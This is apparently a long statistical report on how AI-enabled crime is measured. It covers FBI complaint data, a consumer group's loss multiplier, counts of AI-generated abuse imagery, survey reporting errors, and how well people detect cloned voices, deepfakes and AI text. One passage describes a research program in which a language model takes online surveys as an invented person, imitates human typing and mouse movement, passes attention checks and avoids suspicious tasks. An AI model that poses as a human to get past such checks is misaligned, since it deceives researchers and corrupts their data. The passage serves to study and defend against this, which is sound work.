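The FBI reads too much into the investment figures. All investment scams cost more than $8 billion, compared with $632 million for the AI-related ones, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if every victim had recognised AI and scams using it had caused only 7 per cent of losses.

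The FBI says that each complaint has only one crime type, but the AI-related complaints listed by type add up to 13,496, almost 8,900 short of the total. The listed losses come to about $799 million, so the remaining complaints account for only a tenth of the total losses. An analyst forecasting a particular crime should therefore use the row for that crime and treat the total with caution.

Voice cloning, the best-known AI scam, accounts for little of the reported loss. The FBI reports a little over $5 million lost to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, or about 0.6 per cent of all AI-related losses. Older victims may not have mentioned AI in their complaints. Among people aged 60 and over, 1.6 per cent of complaints were AI-related, compared with 2.7 per cent among people under 18. Older people might encounter less AI-enabled crime, or they might be less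 likely to suspect that AI was involved.

The zero in the ransomware row cannot be used to test the damage model by Murray and colleagues. A firm that finds its files encrypted has little way of knowing whether an AI model helped the attackers get in. The FBI's ransomware loss figures also leave out lost business and recovery work, and recovery was most of the damage in the model's small-firm scenario.

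Gallup's survey gives an idea of how much the FBI count leaves out. Its figure of 1.8 million victims who suspected AI was involved is 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. The survey found that 13 per cent of victims reported to a federal agency, which would suggest about 230,000 reports, but the FBI counted about a tenth as many. Some victims will have gone to the Federal Trade Commission instead, and others will have complained to the FBI without mentioning AI.

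### Comparing one year with the next

The 2025 count is the first, so it can't show growth. A higher 2026 figure would be as hard to interpret as the City of London Police's fivefold rise, because more victims may have learned to mention AI.

Complaint counts in long-standing crime categories can also jump. According to the FBI, phishing complaints from Americans aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. This may not be the surge that Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for in the 2023 data and did not find. Their total covered all ages in a single year, and a seventeenfold rise in one age group is suspiciously large. Complaints about technical-support scams, which also begin with an unexpected message or call, rose by only 21 per cent in the same group. Because each complaint gets a single crime type, a change in how people or analysts choose between overlapping types can move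 thousands of complaints from one category to another. Before attributing the rise to AI, a researcher should reclassify a sample of complaints from both years by the same rules.

### From $893 million to $6.3 billion

Most victims don't report fraud to the authorities. To adjust for this, the July update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies the FBI's $893 million figure for AI-enabled crime by 7.1 and estimates the "true" cost at $6.3 billion. It applies the same multiplier to all other losses, which raises the FBI's total from $20.9 billion to $148 billion.

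In a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 51,200 adults, 14 per cent of fraud victims had reported the crime to the authorities. Dividing one by 0.14 gives the figure of 7.1. Using this figure for AI fraud assumes that people report it as often as other fraud, and that reporting habits haven't changed since 2017, when hardly anyone had heard a cloned voice. The survey can't show whether victims fooled by a convincing fake might report more readily because they feel less ashamed, or less readily because they think the police have no chance of catching anyone.

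There is a more serious problem with the money. The 14 per cent is a share of incidents, and the Federation applies it to dollars. In its original March report, the Consumer Federation of America admits that people may be more likely to report large losses, but keeps the assumption. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 victims, 90 lose $500 each and 10 lose $50,000 each. One in ten of the first group and half of the second report it:

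| | Victims | Reports | Total loss | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost $500 | 90 | 9 | $45,000 | $4,500 |
| Lost $50,000 | 10 | 5 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| All | 100 | 14 (14%) | $545,000 | $254,500 (47%) |

Only 14 per cent of victims report, but they account for 47 per cent of the money lost, so the right multiplier for reported losses is 2.1. Using 7.1, the multiplier for the number of victims, would give $1.8 million, more than three times the true loss. Gallup did find that victims of larger scams were much more likely to report them. The average AI-related complaint to the FBI involves about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints.

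Another error has the opposite effect, because the 14 per cent includes people who told only their local police, and their losses never reach the FBI's website. The share of victims who file with IC3 must be below 14 per cent, and IC3's director estimated in 2018 that it was only 10 to 12 per cent.

The Federation calls its 14 per cent reporting rate conservative, but the studies it cites have rates from 2.6 to 43 per cent, and several are above 14. A Pew survey from April 2025 found that 26 per cent of people who lost money to an online scam or attack had contacted law enforcement. Using that rate would reduce the AI estimate to $3.4 billion. A rate of 43 per cent, which includes reports to banks and customer services, would give $2.1 billion, and 2.6 per cent would give $34 billion.

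Adjusting for the reporting rate doesn't correct errors in which losses are labelled AI-related. The multiplier accounts for victims who reported nothing, but not for those who reported a fraud without realising that AI was involved, whose losses are also missing from the $893 million. It also multiplies the false positives. If a tenth of the losses labelled AI-related came from schemes that merely advertised AI, those schemes would account for $630 million of the $6.3 billion.

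Gallup's results provide a rough comparison. If the scams in which respondents suspected AI cost as much on average as the others, they account for 12 per cent of $68 billion, or about $8 billion. This is reasonably close to $6.3 billion, but both figures depend on what victims noticed. Gallup's margins of error alone also give a range of about $3 billion to $17 billion.

The $148 billion estimate in Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) already includes the $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, although the phrase "added another $6.3 billion" suggests an extra cost. The FBI attaches the AI label to complaints that it has already counted under another heading, so adding the two figures would count the $6.3 billion twice.

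### Counting abuse images and videos

Hotlines that collect reports of child sexual abuse material have recorded the steepest increases. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from American internet companies, counted 4,700 that involved AI-generated material in 2023, the first year it tracked them. Aoukar and colleagues put the 2024 figure at 67,000, a rise of 1,325 per cent. But AI appeared in only about 0.2 per cent of the 29.2 million incidents reported that year.

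The number of reports depends on what companies do as well as on what offenders do. American law requires companies to report abuse material they know about, but not to search for it. Only five AI platforms had registered to send reports by spring 2023, and if a large one starts scanning its users' images, the count can rise sharply without any new abuse. Bracket Foundation mentions two more problems that Stanford researchers had identified. Companies report images they are unsure about as a precaution, and a picture that goes viral generates a new report each time someone posts it. NCMEC's definition also includes text, such as sexual conversations with a chatbot that plays a child, so its total can't be compared with a survey of fake nudes.

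Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse material online and has it removed, counted 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. IWF analysts search for material as well as responding to reports, so the total depends partly on where they look. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that in 2023 the analysts found more than 20,000 suspected AI images on a single dark-web forum in one month, and that 27 per cent were illegal under British law. A year's total can therefore depend on whether analysts find one such forum.

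More hours of searching could not explain the whole increase. If analysts had found videos at the same rate per hour in both years, they would have needed 265 times as many hours in 2025, which no charity could manage. Better-aimed searches are a more plausible partial explanation. The starting figure is also so small that a few missed videos would greatly change the growth rate. If analysts had missed another 100 videos in 2024, the true increase would have been thirtyfold rather than 265-fold.

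A thirtyfold rise would still be huge, and advances in technology give good reason to believe a huge rise occurred. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the videos of 2024 as mostly face swaps or crude synthetic clips, and video generators have improved greatly since. An evaluator who tested those generators could have predicted an increase, but hardly its size. As with deepfake videos of adults, the count is a poor guide to the number of victims, and some of the videos show no identifiable child.

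The IWF could measure how much its searching affects its counts by checking the same sites for the same number of hours each month and publishing those results separately. If AI videos on those sites had risen fiftyfold while the overall count rose 265-fold, the remaining factor of about five would come from wider searching or from offenders moving to new sites.

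## How do reporting errors distort survey estimates of rare crimes?

Suppose 1 per cent of adults have been victims of a crime, and a survey asks 10,000 people about it. Of the 100 victims, 80 say yes. Of the other 9,900 people, 2 per cent also say yes because they misread the question, counted something that wasn't a crime, or made it up. That adds 198 false reports to the 80 true ones. The survey's estimate is therefore 2.78 per cent, almost three times the true figure, and 71 per cent of the people who said yes were not victims.

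Epidemiologists describe such errors with two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of real victims the survey counts (80 per cent here), and specificity is the share of non-victims it correctly leaves out (98 per cent). When a crime is rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity because the non-victims who could answer wrongly far outnumber the victims. If every victim in the example had kept silent, the survey estimate would still have been 1.98 per cent. If half the population had been victims, the estimate would have been 41 per cent, which is too low.

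Several survey estimates of AI-enabled crime are so low that reporting errors could distort them. In the Australian survey of 16- to 18-year-olds, 1.7 per cent said someone had shared a sexual image of them and that AI was involved. If 1.7 per cent of non-victims wrongly reported being victims (a specificity of 98.3 per cent), a survey would produce that figure even if there were no victims.

### Correcting for false positives

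If researchers know the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), they can work back from the share of people who say yes (p) to the true prevalence (π). The yes answers come from victims who are counted correctly and non-victims who are not:

p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0078 / 0.78, which is 1 per cent. The correction works perfectly because the example supplies the specificity. Researchers usually have to guess it, and the same 2.78 per cent then gives very different answers:

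| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 2.3% |
| 98.5% | 1.6% |
| 98% | 1.0% |
| 97.5% | 0.4% |
| 97% | −0.3% |

An error of half a percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate by about 60 per cent, and overstating the rate by one point makes the estimate negative. Errors in sensitivity, the share of victims who say yes, affect the estimate less. If sensitivity were only 60 per cent instead of 80, the corrected figure would be 1.3 per cent.

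To measure specificity, researchers have to question people known not to be victims. If 20 out of 1,000 such people reported being victims, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-positive rate would run from 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, and the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to about 2 per cent. Such people are also hard to identify when victims often fail to notice the crime.

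The usual remedy is therefore to prevent false positives, which is the purpose of the detailed follow-up questions in the British and American crime surveys. If these questions rule out nine in ten of the 198 false victims but also wrongly reject one in twenty of the 80 real ones, 76 real victims and about 20 false ones remain, giving an estimate of 0.96 per cent. This is close to the true rate of 1 per cent partly by luck, because the 20 false victims nearly offset the 24 real ones who were missed.

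### The dispute over defensive gun use

The best-known argument about false positives concerns how often Americans use guns to defend themselves. In the 1990s, the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed 4,997 people by telephone and estimated that there were 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year. The National Academies compared their survey with the federal crime survey, which interviewed about 100,000 people and yielded an estimate of 116,398 a year.

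David Hemenway, a public-health researcher at Harvard, argued in 1997 that false positives could explain nearly all of this twentyfold gap. In a sample of that size, an estimate of 2.5 million defensive gun uses corresponds to about 66 yes answers and the federal figure to about three, so false reports from 63 people, or 1.3 per cent of the sample, would account for the difference. Hemenway pointed to a poll in which 0.6 per cent of Americans, equivalent to 1.2 million people, said they had been in contact with aliens. He also found that the survey's results, when checked against other data, implied that burglary victims who owned a gun and were at home and awake had used it more than 100 per cent of the time.

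Kleck and Gertz (1997) replied that Hemenway had not offered "a scintilla of credible supporting evidence" for a large number of false positives. Hemenway did show only that false positives could explain the result, not that they did. People also have reasons to hide a defensive gun use, especially if they were carrying the gun illegally. But *Defensive Gun Uses*, a report on a later telephone survey, points out that a small share of false reports can produce a large overestimate even if every real user keeps quiet.

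The federal survey has the opposite weakness because only respondents who report one of a list of crimes get questions about self-defence. This removes many false positives but also misses people who scared off an attacker and don't think of themselves as victims. The true number may well lie between the two estimates.

Hemenway's burglary check is the part of the dispute most worth copying. Over half of the scam victims in Gallup's survey told their bank, so banks' records could set a rough upper limit on plausible survey estimates of the number of victims.

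### Teenagers who joke

Some respondents give false answers as a joke. In a large American study of adolescents, pupils filled in a questionnaire at school, and interviewers later visited many of them at home. Nearly all who had claimed to have an artificial limb turned out not to have one, and about a fifth of those who had said they were adopted were not.

Joseph Cimpian, an education researcher at New York University, calls such pupils "mischievous responders". He looks for people who give several unlikely answers to questions unrelated to the study's subject, such as being extremely tall or eating carrots many times a day. He then checks how much the main result changes without them. In a 2018 study of a national health survey, Cimpian and colleagues found that these respondents had inflated differences in drug use between heterosexual boys and other boys. Differences in bullying and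 suicidal thoughts mostly remained without them.

Joke answers inflate estimates of rare experiences, and questions about fake nudes seem likely to attract them. About 27 boys in the Australian youth survey said AI was involved in their online sexual victimization. If ten of them were joking, more than a third of these reports would be false. Cimpian's method can also flag honest respondents, since a few teenagers really are very tall and eat a lot of carrots. Researchers should publish the estimate with and without the flagged respondents.

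### People who answer for money

Online opt-in panels pay small rewards for completed surveys, so some people rush through as many as they can. Answering yes often keeps them in the survey, because researchers tend to screen out people who lack the experience they want to study. Many respondents who look like bots are people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes social networks where people exchange advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering panel accounts for sale.

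Reporting errors can be very large. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources about four things that almost certainly none of them had done. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, 9 per cent said they had received payments from an agency that closed in 1920, 8 per cent said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6 per cent said they used a social network Mercer had invented. In all, 18 per cent said yes to at least one. An earlier experiment by Mercer's employer, the Pew Research Center, found that 12 per cent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

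Mercer then compared three ways of removing these people. One measure of success was how small a share of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions, since almost no one would truthfully do so.

| Method | Respondents removed | Share of the rest who said yes to 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions about impossible experiences | 18% | 1% |
| Commercial screening before the survey | 48% | 2% |
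| Matching names and addresses to voter records | 64% | 12% |

Matching respondents to voter records made the sample worse, because about half declined to give their details, and they were mostly honest people who valued their privacy. Of those who declined, 3 per cent said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed. Trap questions worked well on this measure, but they mainly catch people who say yes too readily and are less likely to catch people who click at random and avoid every trap by chance.

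Bogus respondents also distort comparisons between groups. Mercer's trap questions flagged men more often than women, by 9 percentage points, and were especially likely to flag people who said they were under 30. If bogus respondents tend to claim to be young men, a survey will overcount young male victims. This is one possible reason more men than women reported AI-generated image abuse in the RMIT-led survey.

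That survey's overall rate of 7 per cent is lower than the share of Mercer's respondents who claimed to have been in space. But only 3.2 per cent of the survey's respondents admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images. People who say yes to everything would be among that 3.2 per cent, so they can account for less than half of the 7 per cent, though people who clicked answers at random could account for more.

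Panels that recruit people at random are much better, because nobody can sign up to them for the money. In an earlier Pew study that Mercer cites, 1 to 2 per cent of people on these panels said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 8 per cent of opt-in respondents. But if even 1 per cent of Gallup's sample answered this way, that would be about 52 people, almost as many as the 57 who said that a scam had involved AI. This is a worst case, since someone who says yes to direct questions won't necessarily tick every item in a list.

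### Answers written by language models

Language models can pass the trap questions in surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse like a human, and types with plausible spelling mistakes. Using o4-mini, an OpenAI model that is now far behind the best, it passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks. It never claimed to have been to the moon, and it usually declined tasks that would raise suspicion because most people can't do them, such as writing FORTRAN code.

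AI-generated survey responses can lower or raise an estimate, depending on the aims of whoever runs the program. A model that plays an ordinary person will mostly deny having suffered a rare crime. If such respondents made up a tenth of a sample and all denied it, a prevalence of 1 per cent would appear as 0.9 per cent. Someone who wanted a high figure could distort the estimate more. In a survey of 5,000 people with 50 real victims, adding 50 artificial ones would nearly double the estimate. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased responses would have changed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

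Researchers disagree about whether many such programs are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise the company.

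*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on Amazon's MTurk as AI agents (programs that complete surveys on their own), and at most 1 per cent elsewhere, though the MTurk cases looked more like conventional scripted bots. Differences in the quality of human answers were several times as important as AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't check the tool.

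By contrast, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents on seven platforms failed its tests for AI. Some of those respondents were human, since 2.4 per cent of people tested in person also failed. Correcting for these false positives with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a range of roughly 4 to 40 per cent, assuming the tests catch every AI. The true share is uncertain because the studies used different tests and different mixes of platforms, and it could change quickly as agents get cheaper.

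Respondents who get help from a chatbot are probably more common than fully automated ones. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3 per cent of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. People have little reason to use a chatbot for yes-or-no questions, but crime surveys rely on victims' descriptions to weed out false positives, and a chatbot can write a convincing description of a scam that never happened. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends tracking keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, though Westwood's program types one key at a time. Sampling from a list of addresses and interviewing people in person, as ONS does, is a much stronger defence.

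### Misdated crimes

Telescoping makes estimates too high even when every respondent is honest. Someone asked in June 2026 about the past 12 months may include a scam from April 2025 because it was upsetting and feels recent. People can also remember a recent crime as older than it is, but the older crimes wrongly included tend to outnumber the recent ones wrongly left out.

The error from misdated crimes depends partly on how many people were victims only before the survey period. In the Australian cybercrime survey, Voce and Morgan found that 63.9 per cent of respondents had been victims at some time and 45.5 per cent in the past year, so 18.4 per cent had been victims only before then. If one in ten of that group mistakenly placed a crime in the past year, the past-year figure would be about 1.8 percentage points too high.

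A bounded interview reduces the error. The interviewer questions the same person twice, say six months apart, and keeps a list of the incidents from the first interview. If the person mentions one of them again in the second, the interviewer can leave it out. In a 1960s experiment on home repairs, John Neter and Joseph Waksberg found that householders reported roughly 40 per cent more jobs when interviewers did not check against an earlier interview. For decades the American crime survey used its first interview with each household only as a boundary. Since 2006 it has included those interviews in its estimates, with a statistical adjustment.

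Most surveys about AI question each person only once, so they can't use this method. They can instead first ask whether something has ever happened and then whether it happened in the past year, or remind respondents of a memorable event at the start of the period. Misdating is also somewhat less of a problem for new crimes, because no voice-cloning scams happened before criminals had the tools.

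### Forgetting, shame and refusal

Forgetting and shame reduce sensitivity and push estimates down. Researchers usually measure this effect by interviewing people whom the police already know to be victims. In a study of this kind in San Jose, California, in the early 1970s, about 90 per cent of burglary victims mentioned the crime, compared with 48 per cent of assault victims and 22 per cent of victims of crimes by a relative. All of these people had been in contact with the police, so victims who had told nobody might be even less willing to tell an interviewer.

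Shorter recall periods and specific prompts help people remember. For embarrassing crimes, researchers let respondents type their answers privately instead of saying them aloud. A private online form may encourage a man to disclose that someone is blackmailing him, but it also makes it easier to give joke answers.

Refusal to take part can raise or lower a survey's estimate. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, show that for a rare crime the estimate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the response rate of victims and divided by that of non-victims. If 1 per cent of people are victims, and 40 per cent of victims and 50 per cent of non-victims take part, the survey finds a rate of 0.8 per cent. If victims are keen to tell their story, and 50 per cent of them take part but only 10 per cent of non-victims do, it finds 4.8 per cent. Florêncio and Herley suspect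 that this second kind of error affected a 2007 phishing survey by Gartner, a market-research firm, whose estimate was about ten times those from other kinds of data.

Voce and Morgan told people that their survey was not only for victims, which should reduce the second problem. But they had too few respondents with disabilities (11.8 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent of the population) and probably too few who mainly speak a language other than English. Both groups had higher rates of victimization, so underrepresenting them would lower the national estimate. Weighting can correct such gaps only if respondents resemble the people who didn't respond. Raising the response rate is a better remedy, but it is expensive.

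### One answer worth $10 billion

Estimates of money lost have all these problems, and a single large answer can also distort them. In a survey of 1,000 people that represents 200 million adults, each answer stands for 200,000 people. As Florêncio and Herley point out, one respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 respondents are victims. Nineteen lost $500 each, and one lost $5,000 but accidentally typed $50,000.

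| | Correct answers | One extra zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nineteen victims' losses | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Last victim's loss | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| National estimate | $2.9bn | $11.9bn |
| Median loss | $500 | $500 |

The mistake quadruples the national estimate, and underreporting could not offset it, because reported losses have no upper limit but can't go below zero. Even if the other 19 victims all said they had lost nothing, the total would fall by only $1.9 billion.

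In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission discarded the answers of two people out of nearly 5,000. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to its loss estimate of $15.6 billion. The commission estimated $47 billion in 2004 and $54 billion in 2008, so the apparent drop in 2006 and the later rise could depend on how analysts treated a handful of answers.

A larger sample helps less than one might expect, because a few people suffer most of the losses and even a large survey finds hardly any of them. Florêncio and Herley suggest dividing the mean loss by the median to see how serious the problem is. They consider ordinary sampling inadequate even for American household wealth, where the ratio is about 4. Gallup's mean of $4,371 and median of $500 give a ratio of almost 9. Ignoring weights, each dollar a Gallup respondent reported losing adds about $52,000 to the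 national total, so 13 respondents who each reported losing $100,000 could account for the entire $68 billion.

Gallup at least published the median and a margin of error, so readers can see how uncertain its total is. *Tracking the unseen*, by Doyle and Moschetta, quotes a worldwide figure of $442 billion for scam losses without either. Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate that lacks a measure of how concentrated the losses are, and they conclude that the cybercrime surveys of their time cannot be trusted at all. That conclusion is too harsh for a recent survey that only estimates how many people were victims, because each respondent can add at most one victim to the count.

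Researchers who need to estimate total losses can phone the people who reported the largest losses to check their answers, sample more heavily among groups likely to have large losses, and publish the total with and without the top few answers. Capping extreme values also makes the estimate steadier, but it removes real losses along with false ones.

### Comparing two waves

Forecasters mostly want to know whether a crime is increasing, and some errors matter less for that. Suppose the true prevalence in the first example doubles from 1 to 2 per cent while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The survey's estimate rises from 2.78 to 3.56 per cent. This increase of 0.78 percentage points is fairly close to the real increase of one point, because nearly the same number of false positives appears in both waves. But the estimate grows by only 28 per cent, when the crime has doubled. Forgetting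 has the reverse effect. If a survey misses half the victims in both waves and has no false positives, it finds 0.5 and then 1 per cent, which gives the correct growth rate but only half the increase in points.

| Error, if it stays constant | Change in percentage points | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Nearly correct | Too small |
| Forgetting and shame | Too small | Correct |
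| Different response rates for victims and others | Too small or too large | Nearly correct |
| Telescoping, when growth has just begun | Nearly correct | Too small |

Suppose telescoping leads a fifth of each year's victims to wrongly report the crime again in the following year's survey. If there are 100 victims a year and then 200, the survey counts 120 and then 220, a rise of 83 per cent instead of 100. Errors from extreme losses don't cancel between waves at all, because each wave includes a different handful of people with very large losses.

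None of this helps if the error changes over time. A report for the Bible Society, a British charity, used YouGov polls to claim that monthly churchgoing among 18- to 24-year-olds had risen from 4 per cent in 2018 to 16 per cent in 2024. Lamb reports in *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits* that the society withdrew the report in 2026 after YouGov found potentially fraudulent responses. According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, parts of YouGov's quality controls had not worked properly during the 2024 poll. Bogus respondents often claim to be young, so an increase in bogus answers can be mistaken for a rise in churchgoing among young people.

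The rise in Australian fraud from 9.7 to 11.1 per cent should be treated with some caution for the same reason. Voce and Morgan adjusted for differences in respondents' jobs and internet use, but they also updated which experiences counted as each crime, and they had to assume that the same kinds of people joined the panels in both years. A rise of about 1.5 points in the share of non-victims who wrongly reported fraud would be enough to explain the increase.

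Growing public awareness of AI is the most serious problem of this kind, because it changes both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that in each of two years there are 1,000 fraud victims, and criminals used AI against 100 of them. In the first year, 30 per cent of those 100 realise it, and 2 per cent of the other 900 wrongly suspect AI, so 48 people report an AI fraud. After a year of news stories about deepfakes, the shares rise to 45 and 5 per cent, and 90 people report one. The survey shows an 88 per cent rise in AI-enabled fraud, although nothing about the crime has changed. Better-informed victims account for 15 of the 42 extra reports, and mistaken suspicion accounts for the other 27.

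Asking the same question each year doesn't prevent this, because the respondents have changed. Researchers can estimate part of the effect by asking in every wave about an invented AI crime that sounds plausible but could not have happened. If the share of respondents who say they have suffered it rises from 1 to 2 per cent, a similar rise for a real AI crime is not good evidence of more victims.

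## Can anyone tell that AI was used, and which model?

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a recorded phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) identifies the people behind it as Steven Kramer, a political consultant, and Paul Carpenter, a magician. Carpenter made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs, a service that clones voices for as little as $5 a month.

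Attribution means establishing whether the criminal used AI, which model it was, and whether the crime would have happened anyway. It rarely gets as far as it did in the Biden robocall case. A voter who heard the call might have noticed that Biden sounded odd, but could not have identified ElevenLabs by listening or known whether Kramer would have hired an impressionist if voice cloning had not existed.

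### How well people recognise AI

Barrington and colleagues recorded 220 speakers and cloned their voices with ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without telling them that any voices were artificial, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time, the result that Bengio and colleagues cite. Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 60.8 per cent of the clones, but they also called 32.6 per cent of the real voices artificial.

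Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that listeners could hardly tell voice clones from real voices. Fifty people labelled 42 per cent of clones and 38 per cent of real voices as AI. Another 50 heard the same real voices mixed with generic AI voices, which do not copy a particular person and sound less natural. They labelled only 19 per cent of the real voices as AI. How often people mistake a real voice for AI therefore depends on the other voices they hear.

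Knowing the speaker may not help people much in spotting a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which found accuracy of 60 to 80 per cent, but in one, people recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37 per cent of cases. The experiment closest to a real scam, in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), used scam calls. Participants judged 37.5 per cent of clips correctly, which is worse than guessing, but only 22 people took part.

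People are better at recognising AI-generated faces. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people who chose to take an online quiz, which included portraits from two leading generators of July 2025. On average, they judged 85.2 per cent of the portraits correctly. Among those using a phone, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. If victims' accuracy also falls with age, surveys will miss more of the AI used against older people.

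Newer generators are not always harder to recognise. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people faces from five generators. Accuracy on single images was about 57 per cent for StyleGAN2, from 2020, and 89 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, whose faces tend to look too smooth. For GPT-5 images, accuracy was 75 to 82 per cent.

The researchers then trained half the participants to look for flaws common to all five generators. For three of the five generators, these participants became more likely to call a real photograph fake. Participants who learned only the flaws of the generator in their own test did not. Nobody knows which generator a criminal will use, so a public awareness campaign can't offer generator-specific training and may well increase false suspicion.

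*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested viewers on silent five-second video clips of people speaking, from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Viewers recognised 52.6 per cent of the fakes and 76.0 per cent of the real clips. Nine automatic detectors did no better, scoring between 44 and 70 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people did better, recognising 72 per cent of deepfakes and 79 per cent of real videos. They were equally confident in both kinds of judgement, so asking victims how sure they are may not help to identify mistakes.

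Text is the hardest to judge. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports no significant difference in how 1,054 people rated news written by humans and by six older language models. This evidence is weak because about 98 per cent of the texts were machine-written. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites stronger evidence from six experiments, in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles with 50 to 52 per cent accuracy. It also cites a study in which people who used language models daily for their own writing did much better. In a test described in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI-written academic texts and 64 per cent of human-written ones.

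| Experiment | Material | AI items recognised | Real items called AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 61% | 33% | 28 points |
| Lavan and colleagues | Cloned voices | 42% | 38% | 4 points |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video | 53% | 24% | 29 points |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake video | 72% | 21% | 51 points |
| Lecturers in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* | Academic text | 57% | 36% | 21 points |

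None of these percentages measures how often crime victims recognize AI. The participants in the table knew that some items were artificial, whereas someone who answers the phone isn't listening for AI. But victims answer a survey after discovering the fraud. A grandmother who has since called her grandson knows that he never made the original call, so she can work out that the voice was a clone or an imitation even if she couldn't have heard the difference. The customer of a fraudulent shop has no similar clue about whether a person or AI wrote the product descriptions.

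### From victims' answers to a true share

The victims who report AI in a survey include some who recognised it and some victims of ordinary crime who wrongly suspect it. If the false-attribution rate is the share of ordinary victims who make that mistake, then:

reported AI share = true share × recognition rate + (1 − true share) × false-attribution rate

Rearranged in the same way as the Rogan–Gladen correction, this gives the true share:

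true share = (reported AI share − false-attribution rate) / (recognition rate − false-attribution rate)

Suppose 7 per cent of fraud victims say that AI was involved, and 2 per cent of victims whose fraud did not involve AI wrongly say that it did. If victims recognise 25 per cent of AI-enabled frauds, the true share is (7 − 2)/(25 − 2), or about 22 per cent. If they recognise 80 per cent, it is (7 − 2)/(80 − 2), or about 6 per cent. The same survey result can therefore imply true shares that differ more than threefold, depending on how often victims recognise AI.

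The denominator is the difference in the last column of the table. When this difference is small, victims' answers are almost useless. With the four-point difference that Lavan and colleagues found, an error of one percentage point in the reported share would change the estimated true share by 25 points.

In Gallup's survey of American scam victims, 12 per cent of affected respondents ticked AI or a deepfake. The false-attribution rates from the laboratory can't apply to them. If a third of ordinary victims had wrongly suspected AI, at least a third of all victims would have ticked the box, assuming that victims of AI were no less likely to tick it. By the same reasoning, the false-attribution rate in Gallup's survey was at most 12 per cent. That still leaves a wide range of true shares:

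| False-attribution rate | 25% recognised | 50% recognised | 80% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 24% | 15% |
| 2% | 43% | 21% | 13% |
| 5% | 35% | 16% | 9% |
| 10% | 13% | 5% | 3% |

Gallup's margin of error on the 12 per cent is about three percentage points either way, which is small compared with the table's range of 3 to 48 per cent. Interviewing more people would reduce the margin of error without narrowing that range.

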